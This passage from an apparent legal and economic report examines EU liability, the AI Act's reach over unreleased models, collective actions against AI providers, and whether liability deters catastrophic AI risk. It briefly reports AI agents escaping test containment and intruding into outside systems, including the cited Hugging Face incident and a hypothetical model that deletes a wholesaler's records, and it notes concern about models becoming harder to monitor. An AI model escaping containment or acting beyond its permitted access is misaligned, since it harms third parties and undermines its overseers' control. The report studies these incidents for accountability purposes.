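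An American provider could also argue for California law under Article 5, the special rule for products. The applicable law under this rule normally depends on where the product was marketed, but the law of the defendant's home country applies if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the claimant's country. The argument is weak if the provider already sells similar models in the EU, and the claim is really about a badly run test rather than a product. Even if German law applies, Article 17 requires the court to take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the test took place.

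A claimant could ask a US federal court for help getting evidence. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code allows federal courts to order companies in their district to produce evidence for foreign lawsuits, including those the claimant has not yet filed. The judge can refuse the request.

Collecting the money may be harder. The wholesaler can enforce a German or French judgment against the provider's assets anywhere in the EU, such as its shares in an Irish subsidiary. To reach assets in California, it would need a court there to recognise the judgment. An accidental intrusion is a weak connection between the provider and the country where the wholesaler sued, and the court could refuse if it thought the connection was too weak.

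The wholesaler could instead sue in the United States, where litigation over the Hugging Face incident has begun. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November, and OpenAI replied that the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Neither plaintiff is a company whose systems the models entered, so the lawsuits may not show how an American court would treat a claim like the wholesaler's.

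### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The text of the AI Act supports arguments both for and against applying it to models before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for those activities before release. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and risks from development can arise before release.

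The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gori replied that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. This matters particularly when companies use unreleased models to develop the next ones.

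The Commission's view is easiest to defend for a model that the provider later releases, because the provider will have to show that it assessed the model's risks before release. The view is much harder to defend for a prototype that the company never intends to sell, so OpenAI's description of its prototype could matter legally. However, it would be odd if a company had fewer duties for its most capable model just because it did not release that model.

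Recital 97 exempts a model used solely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for the provider's commercial products might not qualify.

The dispute matters more to the Commission than to the wholesaler, because a claim under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code or French law for a carelessly run test would not depend on whether the AI Act applies. A German claim under section 823(2) for breach of the Act would require the Act to apply, though.

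### What the Commission has asked the companies

According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Euronews described the requests as the first enforcement test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all.

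One difficulty is establishing which of the models were already on the EU market. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

It is also unclear which incidents companies must report, because the Act does not say precisely how serious an incident must be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

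Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The known incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, so the companies may argue that it cannot fine them for those incidents, even though the duties already applied.

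The replies could name EU companies that do not know a model entered their systems. Those companies would have no right to see the replies, because only the provider under investigation can inspect the Commission's file.

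## Bringing one action for many people

The claimants in Case A and Case B have each lost enough to consider suing. Someone who has lost €200 will rarely sue, because a lawyer would cost more. A company that wrongly takes €200 from each of half a million people might therefore never have to pay most of it back. To address this, the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), requires every member state to let certain organisations sue a business on behalf of many consumers at once.

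### Who can sue, and for what

The claimant is a "qualified entity", an organisation or public body that a member state has approved to represent consumers. An organisation that wants to sue in another member state must be non-profit, have at least 12 months of public work in consumer protection, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. Member states can set their own criteria for domestic actions.

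The directive defines a consumer as an individual acting outside their trade or profession, and a trader as anyone acting within theirs. Neither definition requires the consumer to have a contract with the trader. An organisation can therefore sue a model provider on behalf of people who used the provider's model through an integrator's product.

The organisation can seek an injunction, compensation, or both. An injunction orders a company to stop an unlawful practice. To get one, the organisation does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was careless, and consumers do not have to sign up.

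Compensation is much harder to obtain, because the directive creates no new right to damages. Under Article 9, consumers can receive only the remedies that EU or national law already allows. A group claiming that a model was carelessly tested still has to prove the carelessness and the damage, and each member's loss may have a different cause.

The directive does help organisations get evidence. Under Article 18, once an organisation has produced the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the defendant or a third party to disclose more, within the limits of national procedural law. An organisation suing the model provider over the wellbeing chatbot could therefore ask for the wellbeing company's instructions without suing that company too. The disclosure rule in the revised Product Liability Directive covers only the parties to the lawsuit.

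The losing side pays the winner's costs, subject to national rules, and individual consumers normally pay nothing. The organisation bringing the action therefore carries the risk, and many need a financier. In an Austrian consumer association's action against Meta in Hamburg, the financier will receive 9.5% of any compensation, according to heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model*. A financier may not fund a case against its competitor, so one AI company could not pay for a consumer action against another.

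Ireland bans outside funding of lawsuits altogether, under a statute of 1634. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ireland has had one Big Tech class action in five years*, reported that it is the only EU country with such a ban. The Global Legal Post's *Collective redress in Ireland after the 2023 Act* (2026) also predicts that funding constraints will shape Ireland's collective redress procedure, which began in April 2024. These constraints matter for model providers because OpenAI and Anthropic supply EU business customers through Irish subsidiaries. But claimants do not always have to sue an Irish-based company in Ireland, and organisations have taken Meta and TikTok to court in Germany and the Netherlands.

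### The laws that an action can enforce

An action under the directive must concern a breach of an EU law listed in its annex. Several of those laws could apply to a model provider.

Article 110 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 110* page, added the whole Act to the list as number 68, a number the Digital Services Act already had. Because the AI Act gives nobody a right to damages, its main use here is to seek injunctions. A consumer organisation could ask a court to order a provider to mitigate a risk under Article 55, even though the Commission does not accept complaints from the public about breaches of that article.

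The provider would answer that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The organisation could reply that Article 110 makes no exception for those rules, and that the list includes the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission also enforces. The organisation's reading of the list is probably better, but a national judge may hesitate to decide how a frontier model should be tested while the Commission is investigating the same company.

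The list still names the 1985 Product Liability Directive, but under the revised directive, references to the old one count as references to the new one. An organisation could therefore claim compensation for people injured by a defective model.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-material damage. That makes it more useful than the AI Act against a company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered €100 suitable compensation for merely losing control of one's data in a Facebook leak, according to *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. vzbv then brought a collective action for the people affected.

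The list also includes EU laws on misleading commercial practices and on contracts for digital services. These laws can cover purely financial losses, which product liability does not. However, they mainly help when the model provider sells its own app to consumers.

### What the withdrawn proposal would have added

Article 6 of the 2022 proposal would have added the AI Liability Directive to the list too. Under the proposal, as circulated by the Council of the EU, a person acting for several injured people also counted as a claimant. An organisation could then have brought a negligence claim for a group and used the proposal's rules of evidence.

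Without that entry, the directive does not oblige a member state to allow a representative action for ordinary negligence. German law nevertheless allows collective actions for consumers' civil claims against businesses generally, and the Dutch procedure is broader still. The Irish act covers only breaches of listed legislation, so the missing entry matters more there.

The entry might also have been less useful than it looked, because the directive covers breaches by traders, whereas the proposal mainly set out what courts should presume and which evidence they could order. A defendant could have argued that a company cannot breach a presumption. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since accepting it would have left the entry with almost no effect.

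The loss of the presumptions themselves is more serious, because it also affects groups suing for negligence in Germany and the Netherlands.

### The Netherlands and Germany

Member states choose whether a compensation claim covers only consumers who join it (opt-in) or all affected consumers except those who leave it (opt-out). Consumers who live in another country always have to opt in.

The Netherlands uses an opt-out system for its own residents, under an act known as the WAMCA. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court first decides whether the organisation is suitable and whether the claims have enough in common. If several organisations have sued, it chooses one to represent the group. It then defines the group and gives its members at least a month to opt out. The case must also have a close connection to the Netherlands, a requirement that Dutch courts interpret strictly.

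Dutch courts have become stricter about who may represent a group. On 17 July 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in an action against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce that the appeal court had applied too lenient a test for representativeness, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026). The case concerns the data of ten million Dutch internet users. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) interprets the judgment as requiring genuine support from the people represented. If that is right, an organisation would now have to find supporters even in an opt-out action.

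In Germany, consumers have to enter their claims in a public register. They can do so until three weeks after the oral hearing ends, so they can see how the case is going before they decide. The claims must also be essentially similar. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) reported that a Berlin appeal court had dismissed an action against the platform X on this ground. The court held that non-material damage from alleged GDPR breaches differs too much from person to person. The Federal Court of Justice may still overturn the decision.

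The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had been more receptive in October 2025, in an action against TikTok. CMS concluded in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025) that the decision made the Netherlands still more open to collective privacy claims. An organisation suing a model provider over training data would therefore have good reason to prefer Amsterdam to Berlin.

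### 500,000 users who each lose €200

Suppose a model provider sells subscriptions to its own chatbot and advertises its best model, but secretly answers most questions with a cheaper one. Each of 500,000 subscribers overpays by €200 in a year, a total of €100 million. Suppose also that 3% of subscribers would join an opt-in action and 2% would leave an opt-out action.

A financier spends €1.5 million on the case in return for 10% of the compensation, the most that German law allows. If the organisation wins, the provider reimburses €500,000 of that spending. If it loses, the financier also pays €500,000 towards the provider's costs. These figures are invented, and the table uses the same costs and 10% share for both countries to keep the comparison simple.

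| | Opt-in, everyone lives in Germany | Opt-out, everyone lives in the Netherlands | Dutch action, but only 50,000 users live there |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 15,000 | 490,000 | 62,500 |
| Total compensation | €3 million | €98 million | €12.5 million |
| Financier's 10% | €300,000 | €9.8 million | €1.25 million |
| Financier's result after a win | Loses €700,000 | Gains €8.8 million | Gains €250,000 |
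| Financier's result after a defeat | Loses €2 million | Loses €2 million | Loses €2 million |

The financier would lose money on the opt-in action even if it succeeded. At least 50,000 people, or 10% of subscribers, would have to join for it to break even after a win. If the chance of winning were only 50%, 150,000 would have to join. A consumer organisation with public funding might still sue, but the provider would keep €97 million, so it would have less reason to avoid the practice.

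The last column shows why a Dutch action cannot easily serve the whole EU. The action automatically covers the 50,000 Dutch residents, of whom 49,000 stay in, but the other 450,000 users have to join. If 3% of them do, that adds only 13,500 people. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems overlooked this when calculating what Meta might owe for training AI on its users' data. According to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025), he multiplied more than 400 million European users by about €500 each. The resulting €200 billion assumes that every user is part of a successful claim.

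Even with opt-out, users might receive less in total than the €98 million the provider would owe, because some might never collect their money. In this example, the provider could refund every subscriber directly because it has their payment details. If people had used the model through hundreds of integrators' products, the organisation would first have to find out who those users were.

### Actions against AI developers in 2025 and 2026

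Several consumer actions have concerned Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram data to train its models. In the first, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) sought an urgent injunction, arguing that the training breached the GDPR. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the application on 23 May 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025), and Meta began training four days later. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, records that the Irish data protection authority had not prohibited the training but had asked Meta to report on its safeguards in October 2025.

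The Dutch foundation SOMI applied for a similar ban in June 2025, but a court in Schleswig refused the application for lack of urgency. SOMI then brought a collective action for damages on behalf of users in Germany. The action relies on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, as MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reported in February. SOMI also challenges the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot, so part of the action concerns what an AI product does to its users. If other courts follow the Berlin decision on similarity, the damages claim will be difficult.

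The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, which Schrems founded, sent Meta a warning letter in 2025 and said that injunctions and then a separate damages action could follow. In its list of collective actions, noyb describes an injunction against Meta as "planned".

The most successful action so far was against xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and the platform X. In late 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). People used it to create sexual images of others without their consent. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online abuse, sued under the WAMCA (Offlimits, 2026, *Summons in Summary Proceedings*).

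According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Ruling Offlimits Grok* (2026), Offlimits applied for the urgent hearing on 19 February. The court banned the practice five weeks later, on 26 March. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) called the ruling one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to Offlimits (2026). The order protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits argues that xAI cannot offer the feature anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live.

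The Grok ruling shows that a collective action can reach a model provider directly. But the ruling was an injunction, so the people in the pictures would need a further claim for compensation.

Other group claims concern copyright. An organisation of Danish news publishers announced in February 2026 that it was taking OpenAI to court over its training data (Rønde, 2026, *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*). Dutch writers and journalists have formally demanded that Meta stop using their texts (European Federation of Journalists, *Writers and journalists demand that Meta ends illegal use of their texts*). These claimants act as professionals, so they cannot use the Representative Actions Directive.

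### Which harms fit a collective action

A collective action works best when a company has treated everyone the same way, as with misleading advertising, an unfair contract term or the unlawful use of personal data. The court can decide once whether the practice was lawful, and may be able to calculate each person's loss with a simple formula.

Injuries are much harder to combine. Suppose the wellbeing chatbot recommended fasting to 2,000 people who take medicine. One faints, another develops an eating disorder, and another had decided to fast before opening the app. The model's flaw is the same in each conversation, but a court would have to examine each claimant's medical records and personal decisions. Taylor Wessing suggests dividing claimants into categories in such cases, which would help a court set damages but not determine why a particular person fell ill.

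An organisation could instead ask the court to decide only what the claims have in common, such as whether the model was defective. Germany has a separate procedure for this, in which consumers register and then use the result in their own lawsuits. That would spare each of them the cost of testing the model. Once a decision that the company broke the law is final, Article 15 of the Representative Actions Directive also allows people in other member states to use it as evidence in their own claims for compensation over the same practice.

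The directive does not cover businesses, so the wholesaler in Case B could not use it, even if the escaped model had harmed a hundred other wholesalers in the same way. Some national laws do cover businesses. Germany treats companies with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets as consumers for this purpose, so the nine-person wellbeing company might be able to join an action against its own supplier. The Dutch procedure is open to businesses of any size if the case is closely enough connected to the Netherlands.

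Actions brought on behalf of many people are least suited to harm to the public at large. If a model floods an election campaign with false stories, an organisation might obtain an injunction by showing a breach of a listed law that could harm consumers' interests. It would be very unlikely to obtain compensation, because no identifiable group of consumers has suffered a loss that a court could measure.

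## Whether compensation rules could deter catastrophic risk

Courts can compensate few of the losses from a disaster that harms the public at large, but liability would still be useful if it made the disaster less likely. A model provider that expects to pay for harm has a financial incentive to test its models more thoroughly and contain them better. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the harm the provider would pay for, which is very little for the largest harms.

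### The economic argument and a simple formula

No company can remove every risk, because precautions cost money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimises this sum:

x + p(x) × H

Here x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident with those precautions, and H is the harm the accident would do. Where the sum is smallest, one more euro of precautions prevents one euro of expected harm. If a company always had to pay for all of H, this sum would be its own total cost, and it would choose the efficient level of care out of self-interest, without a regulator telling it which precautions to take.

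In reality, some defendants never end up in court and others cannot pay, two problems that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat separately. A simple formula combines them. The share of the expected harm that a developer faces is:

q × min(H, A) ÷ H

A is the value of the assets claimants can reach, and q is the chance that a court holds the developer liable. The developer can pay at most the smaller of H and A.

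Suppose, with invented figures, that A is €50 billion and q is 50%. The last column of the table shows how much a precaution saves the developer if it prevents €100 million of expected harm. Such a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points for the €1 billion harm, but by only 0.001 percentage points for the €10 trillion harm.

| Harm | Most the developer can pay | Share of the harm it faces | Saving from the precaution |
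|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €1 billion | 50% | €50 million |
| €100 billion | €50 billion | 25% | €25 million |
| €10 trillion | €50 billion | 0.25% | €250,000 |

A €40 million precaution is worth taking for society in all three cases, but it saves the developer more than it costs only in the first case.

### Why the incentive weakens for the largest harms

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

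Even a very large company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but both have grown much larger since mid-2025, when the figures were current. None of these companies could pay for a harm of €10 trillion.

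A developer's market value also overstates what claimants could collect. Much of it consists of algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of its staff. A disaster could destroy the reputation, and the staff could leave, since California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. If claimants can reach only a European subsidiary, the assets available to pay them may be a small fraction of the group's wealth.

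Insurance rarely covers the shortfall. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for each error, so a policy with a $5 million cap pays no more than that for one data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits. A company may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which further reduces what it stands to lose.

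q also falls for the worst outcomes, because courts might not function after a pandemic that killed a large part of the population, and human extinction would leave no courts or claimants.

The law also excludes much of the harm from compensation. If a cyberattack causes €100 billion of harm but only €30 billion of it is compensable, the developer in the example faces 15% of the harm instead of 25%, even though it could afford to pay more. Lost trust in elections or public institutions would not be compensable.

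### What the 2022 proposal and the 2024 study would have changed

The 2022 proposal would have raised q, the chance that a provider is held liable, because disclosure orders and presumptions make claims easier to win. The 2024 study's version would have raised it further for model providers. Neither would have added to a provider's assets. The proposal did not make insurance compulsory, although Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the need for it after five years.

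If the new rules had increased q from 50% to 80%, the developer's expected liability would have been 80% of the €1 billion harm and 40% of the €100 billion harm, but only 0.4% of the €10 trillion harm.

Such rules can increase the assets available to claimants in one way, by letting them win against the model provider instead of only against a small integrator. A victim can then reach billions of euros instead of a few hundred thousand. This matters for ordinary and fairly large accidents, but makes no practical difference when the harm is many times the provider's wealth.

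The 2022 proposal might have had a stronger effect than these percentages suggest, because it concerned fault-based liability. Shavell showed that judgment-proof defendants have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company pays nothing under negligence but is only less likely to have to pay under strict liability.

Take a precaution that costs €70 million and halves the yearly chance of a €100 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents €100 million of expected harm, so a careful developer should take it. With assets of €50 billion and q at 80%, a developer that skips it expects to pay:

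0.2% × 80% × €50 billion = €80 million

Under strict liability, the precaution would halve the expected payment of €80 million. The developer would not take it, because it would cost €70 million and save only €40 million. Under negligence, it would save the whole €80 million, so the developer would take it. If q were still 50%, the saving under negligence would be €50 million and the developer would skip it. Easier proof could therefore change the decision for a €100 billion harm. It would not do so for a €10 trillion harm that is a hundred times less likely, because the expected payment is only €800,000.

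This advantage of negligence depends on courts being able to tell careful developers from careless ones, which is difficult when there is no settled way to test a frontier model. Negligence also gives developers no reason to consider whether they should build a dangerous model at all, because they do not pay for harm that occurs despite due care.

### Compulsory insurance, caps and the nuclear model

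A developer with limited assets has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets who insured against the full $100,000 loss would spend 70% of the premium on covering losses that victims would otherwise bear. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory, as the EU does for cars. Neither the AI Act nor the revised Product Liability Directive requires model providers to be insured.

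If the developer in the example had to buy €20 billion of cover and q stayed at 50%, the developer and its insurer would together face 35% of the €100 billion harm but only 0.35% of the €10 trillion harm. The extra money would help victims of medium-sized disasters. For the largest risks, insurance is useful mainly if the insurer makes the developer more careful, for example by inspecting its tests and charging more when it finds weak controls.

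Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot. An insurer could check whether a test environment has an open internet connection, but would find it much harder to judge whether researchers had overlooked a dangerous ability in a new model.

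Trout argues that insurance could improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. But the market is unlikely to provide such cover without a legal requirement. Trout therefore proposes a narrow duty to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not simply insure itself through its own subsidiary. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research.)

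Liability caps weaken deterrence because they limit what even a well-funded developer can lose. The 1985 Product Liability Directive allows member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. If injuries caused €1 billion in harm and q were 50%, that cap would reduce the manufacturer's expected share of the cost from 50% to about 4%. The revised directive abolishes this option, which gives providers of newer products a stronger incentive to prevent harm.

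International nuclear law combines all of these tools. The Paris Convention, which applies in much of western Europe, makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault and exempts its suppliers, even if a part they supplied failed. Concentrating liability on one company is called channelling. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee. Countries may cap its liability, but the cap must be at least €700 million. Public funds cover some of the remaining damage.

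Channelling removes the dispute about who caused the accident, so it brings q close to 100%. But with a cap of €700 million, the operator is liable for 70% of a €1 billion harm, 0.7% of a €100 billion harm and 0.007% of a €10 trillion harm. The last two shares are far lower than the AI developer's in the example. Nuclear liability law makes it easier for victims to be paid up to the cap, but plant safety depends mainly on licences and inspections.

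Trout nevertheless thinks that channelling would suit AI insurance, because a single liable company gives insurers a clear risk to monitor. But the cap would be hard to justify for a rich frontier developer.

### Whether liability increases spending on safety

All of this assumes that companies respond to liability in the first place. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, doubts it. The study states that there is "no evidence of product liability increasing ex ante safety investments", meaning investments before an accident. It credits safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation instead. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, Boeing's share price fell long before any court could have ruled. (The strict liability that Bertolini recommends for high-risk systems is meant to compensate victims.)

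One of Bertolini's main examples is a 1994 US law that protected makers of small aircraft from product liability claims. Bertolini says the number of accidents was unchanged 20 years later, but the study Bertolini cites, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt. Tabarrok put the reduction at about 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

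This finding does not show whether liability makes manufacturers invest in safety. The exemption applied only once an aircraft was 18 years old, long after the manufacturer had designed and built it. The study measured the behaviour of people who controlled the aircraft, whereas victims of a catastrophic AI accident would usually have no control over the AI system.

Bertolini also relies on Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, who reviewed studies of three industries in the United States:

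- For small aircraft, manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents did not fall any faster.
- For cars, a statistical study of the years 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect on deaths. Case studies of five safety problems concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements, although it may have hastened some.
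- For a childhood vaccine, lawsuits rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

These studies support Bertolini's view for widely sold products in regulated industries, but they do not rule out a deterrent effect elsewhere. Accident rates depend on many other things, and a company can spend more on safety without visibly changing national statistics. Polinsky and Shavell themselves call the literature limited, and suggest that liability may matter more where regulation and consumer pressure are weaker. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised their article, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

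Liability can make accidents more common. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that rising liability costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Something similar could conceivably happen with AI if liability makes safer new models so expensive that customers keep using older ones.

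Bertolini also notes that the United States has tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, while 25 EU countries had 798 in total between 2000 and 2016. Since European products are roughly as safe as American ones, Bertolini sees no link between lawsuits and safety. But many manufacturers sell the same products in both markets. If fear of American lawsuits made those products safer, European buyers would benefit too, so the comparison would not show the effect.

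The distinction between customers and strangers matters more for catastrophic risk. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company harms people who are not its customers, because those people cannot punish it by buying from someone else. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The wholesaler in Case B was not a customer of the model provider, and most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or pathogen would not be either.

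Studies of pollution, which mostly harms strangers, do find that companies adjust their safety spending to the liability they expect. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examined a US Supreme Court decision that protected some parent companies from paying for their subsidiaries' environmental damage. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution, not because they produced more.

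Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule requiring oil and gas companies to insure against damage they might otherwise have avoided paying for by going bankrupt. Insurers based premiums partly on each company's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Small companies' environmental results improved substantially, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records.

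Bertolini's statement therefore fairly summarizes the research on a few consumer products, but it is too broad as a guide to AI. The pollution studies, however, concern losses that a company or its insurer can pay, so they cannot show how a developer would respond to a one-in-100,000 chance of causing €10 trillion in harm.

### Small accidents with the same causes

The best reply to the formula is that a developer cannot always separate small risks from large ones. In Case B, a weak barrier let a model escape and delete order records. The same barrier might later fail to contain a model able to shut down a power grid. If the provider strengthens the barrier to avoid compensating more wholesalers, it also reduces the larger risk, even though no court could make it pay for that larger harm.

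Lawsuits can also change behaviour by revealing information. A claimant who obtains a provider's test results may expose a flaw that affects other models, and Polinsky and Shavell note that publicity from litigation can prompt customers and regulators to act. An insurer can ask for similar information before any accident and refuse cover until the provider corrects a problem. Both can work even if the provider could not pay for a catastrophe.

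The strength of this reply depends on how closely the risks are connected. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, acknowledged in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning signs without much reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a provider might train its models not to delete strangers' files but not strengthen the barrier around its tests. The next escape could then go unnoticed until a more capable model did serious damage. Some dangers may not produce small accidents first. A model that helps someone make a pathogen might do no measurable harm until the pathogen spreads.

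The wholesaler's claim may also be too small to deter a provider. It may be worth only €1 million after a court deducts the costs the wholesaler avoided, and a company that spends billions on computing power will not redesign its testing for that amount.

### Punitive damages for near-misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, a large sum on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked such a disaster. The developer would then pay for the possible catastrophe in advance, while it still has the money and the courts still function.

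Suppose that a model's release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a €10 trillion harm, which amounts to €100 million of expected harm. Under ordinary liability, the developer in the example expects to pay only €250,000. Suppose also that the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near-miss like Case B, and that victims of a near-miss win half the time. If courts added €2 billion in punitive damages to each successful claim, the developer would expect to pay:

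10% × 50% × €2 billion = €100 million

The threatened payment now equals the expected harm, and €2 billion is well within the developer's assets of €50 billion.

Weil wants the amount owed to depend strongly on how closely the smaller harm is connected with the catastrophic one. A developer would owe a lot for an accident if preventing it would also make a catastrophe less likely, and much less if its causes were unrelated. This would partly address the problem of companies merely suppressing warning signs.

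A court would struggle to set the award because it would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in a million, the right award in the example would be €200 million, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be €20 billion. Experts' estimates of the risks of advanced AI differ by at least that factor of 100. But regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how much safety to require, so the problem is not unique to Weil's proposal.

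By February 2026, Weil's proposal combined punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026). Insurance would cover harms too large for a developer's own assets, and punitive damages would cover harms too large for insurers.

This would be difficult under European law. In most member states, damages are supposed to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the harm, and no better. The wholesaler in Case B lost at most €3 million, so almost all of a €2 billion award would be for a catastrophe that did not happen. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but refused to enforce $400,000 in punitive damages.

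EU law also disfavours punitive damages. The recitals of the Representative Actions Directive advise against them, and those of the Rome II Regulation let a court refuse to apply foreign law that would lead to excessive ones. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that full compensation under the GDPR does not require punitive damages.

European legal systems do not rule out punitive damages entirely. Irish courts can award exemplary damages, a form of punitive damages, and Italy's highest court accepted in 2017 that foreign punitive awards do not automatically violate Italian public policy. But courts usually award them to punish especially bad conduct. The damages Weil proposes would depend on the size of the risk, and a developer might owe billions without having acted maliciously. A European court could hardly introduce such a rule without legislation.

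Lawmakers could avoid this problem by having developers pay the state instead of the victim. Trout suggests that governments insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge premiums that reflect the risk. The premiums would work like a tax on dangerous activity, and the state could spend the money on safety research. Developers would have the same incentive as under Weil's proposal, but no claimant would receive a windfall, and developers would pay before any near-miss occurred.

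### Fines and direct safety duties

The Commission can already fine a model provider for breaching the AI Act, even if nobody has been hurt. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. If skipping a required precaution carried a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be €75 million. That is enough to make the provider take the €40 million precaution from the first example, whereas the threat of liability for a €10 trillion harm was worth only €250,000.

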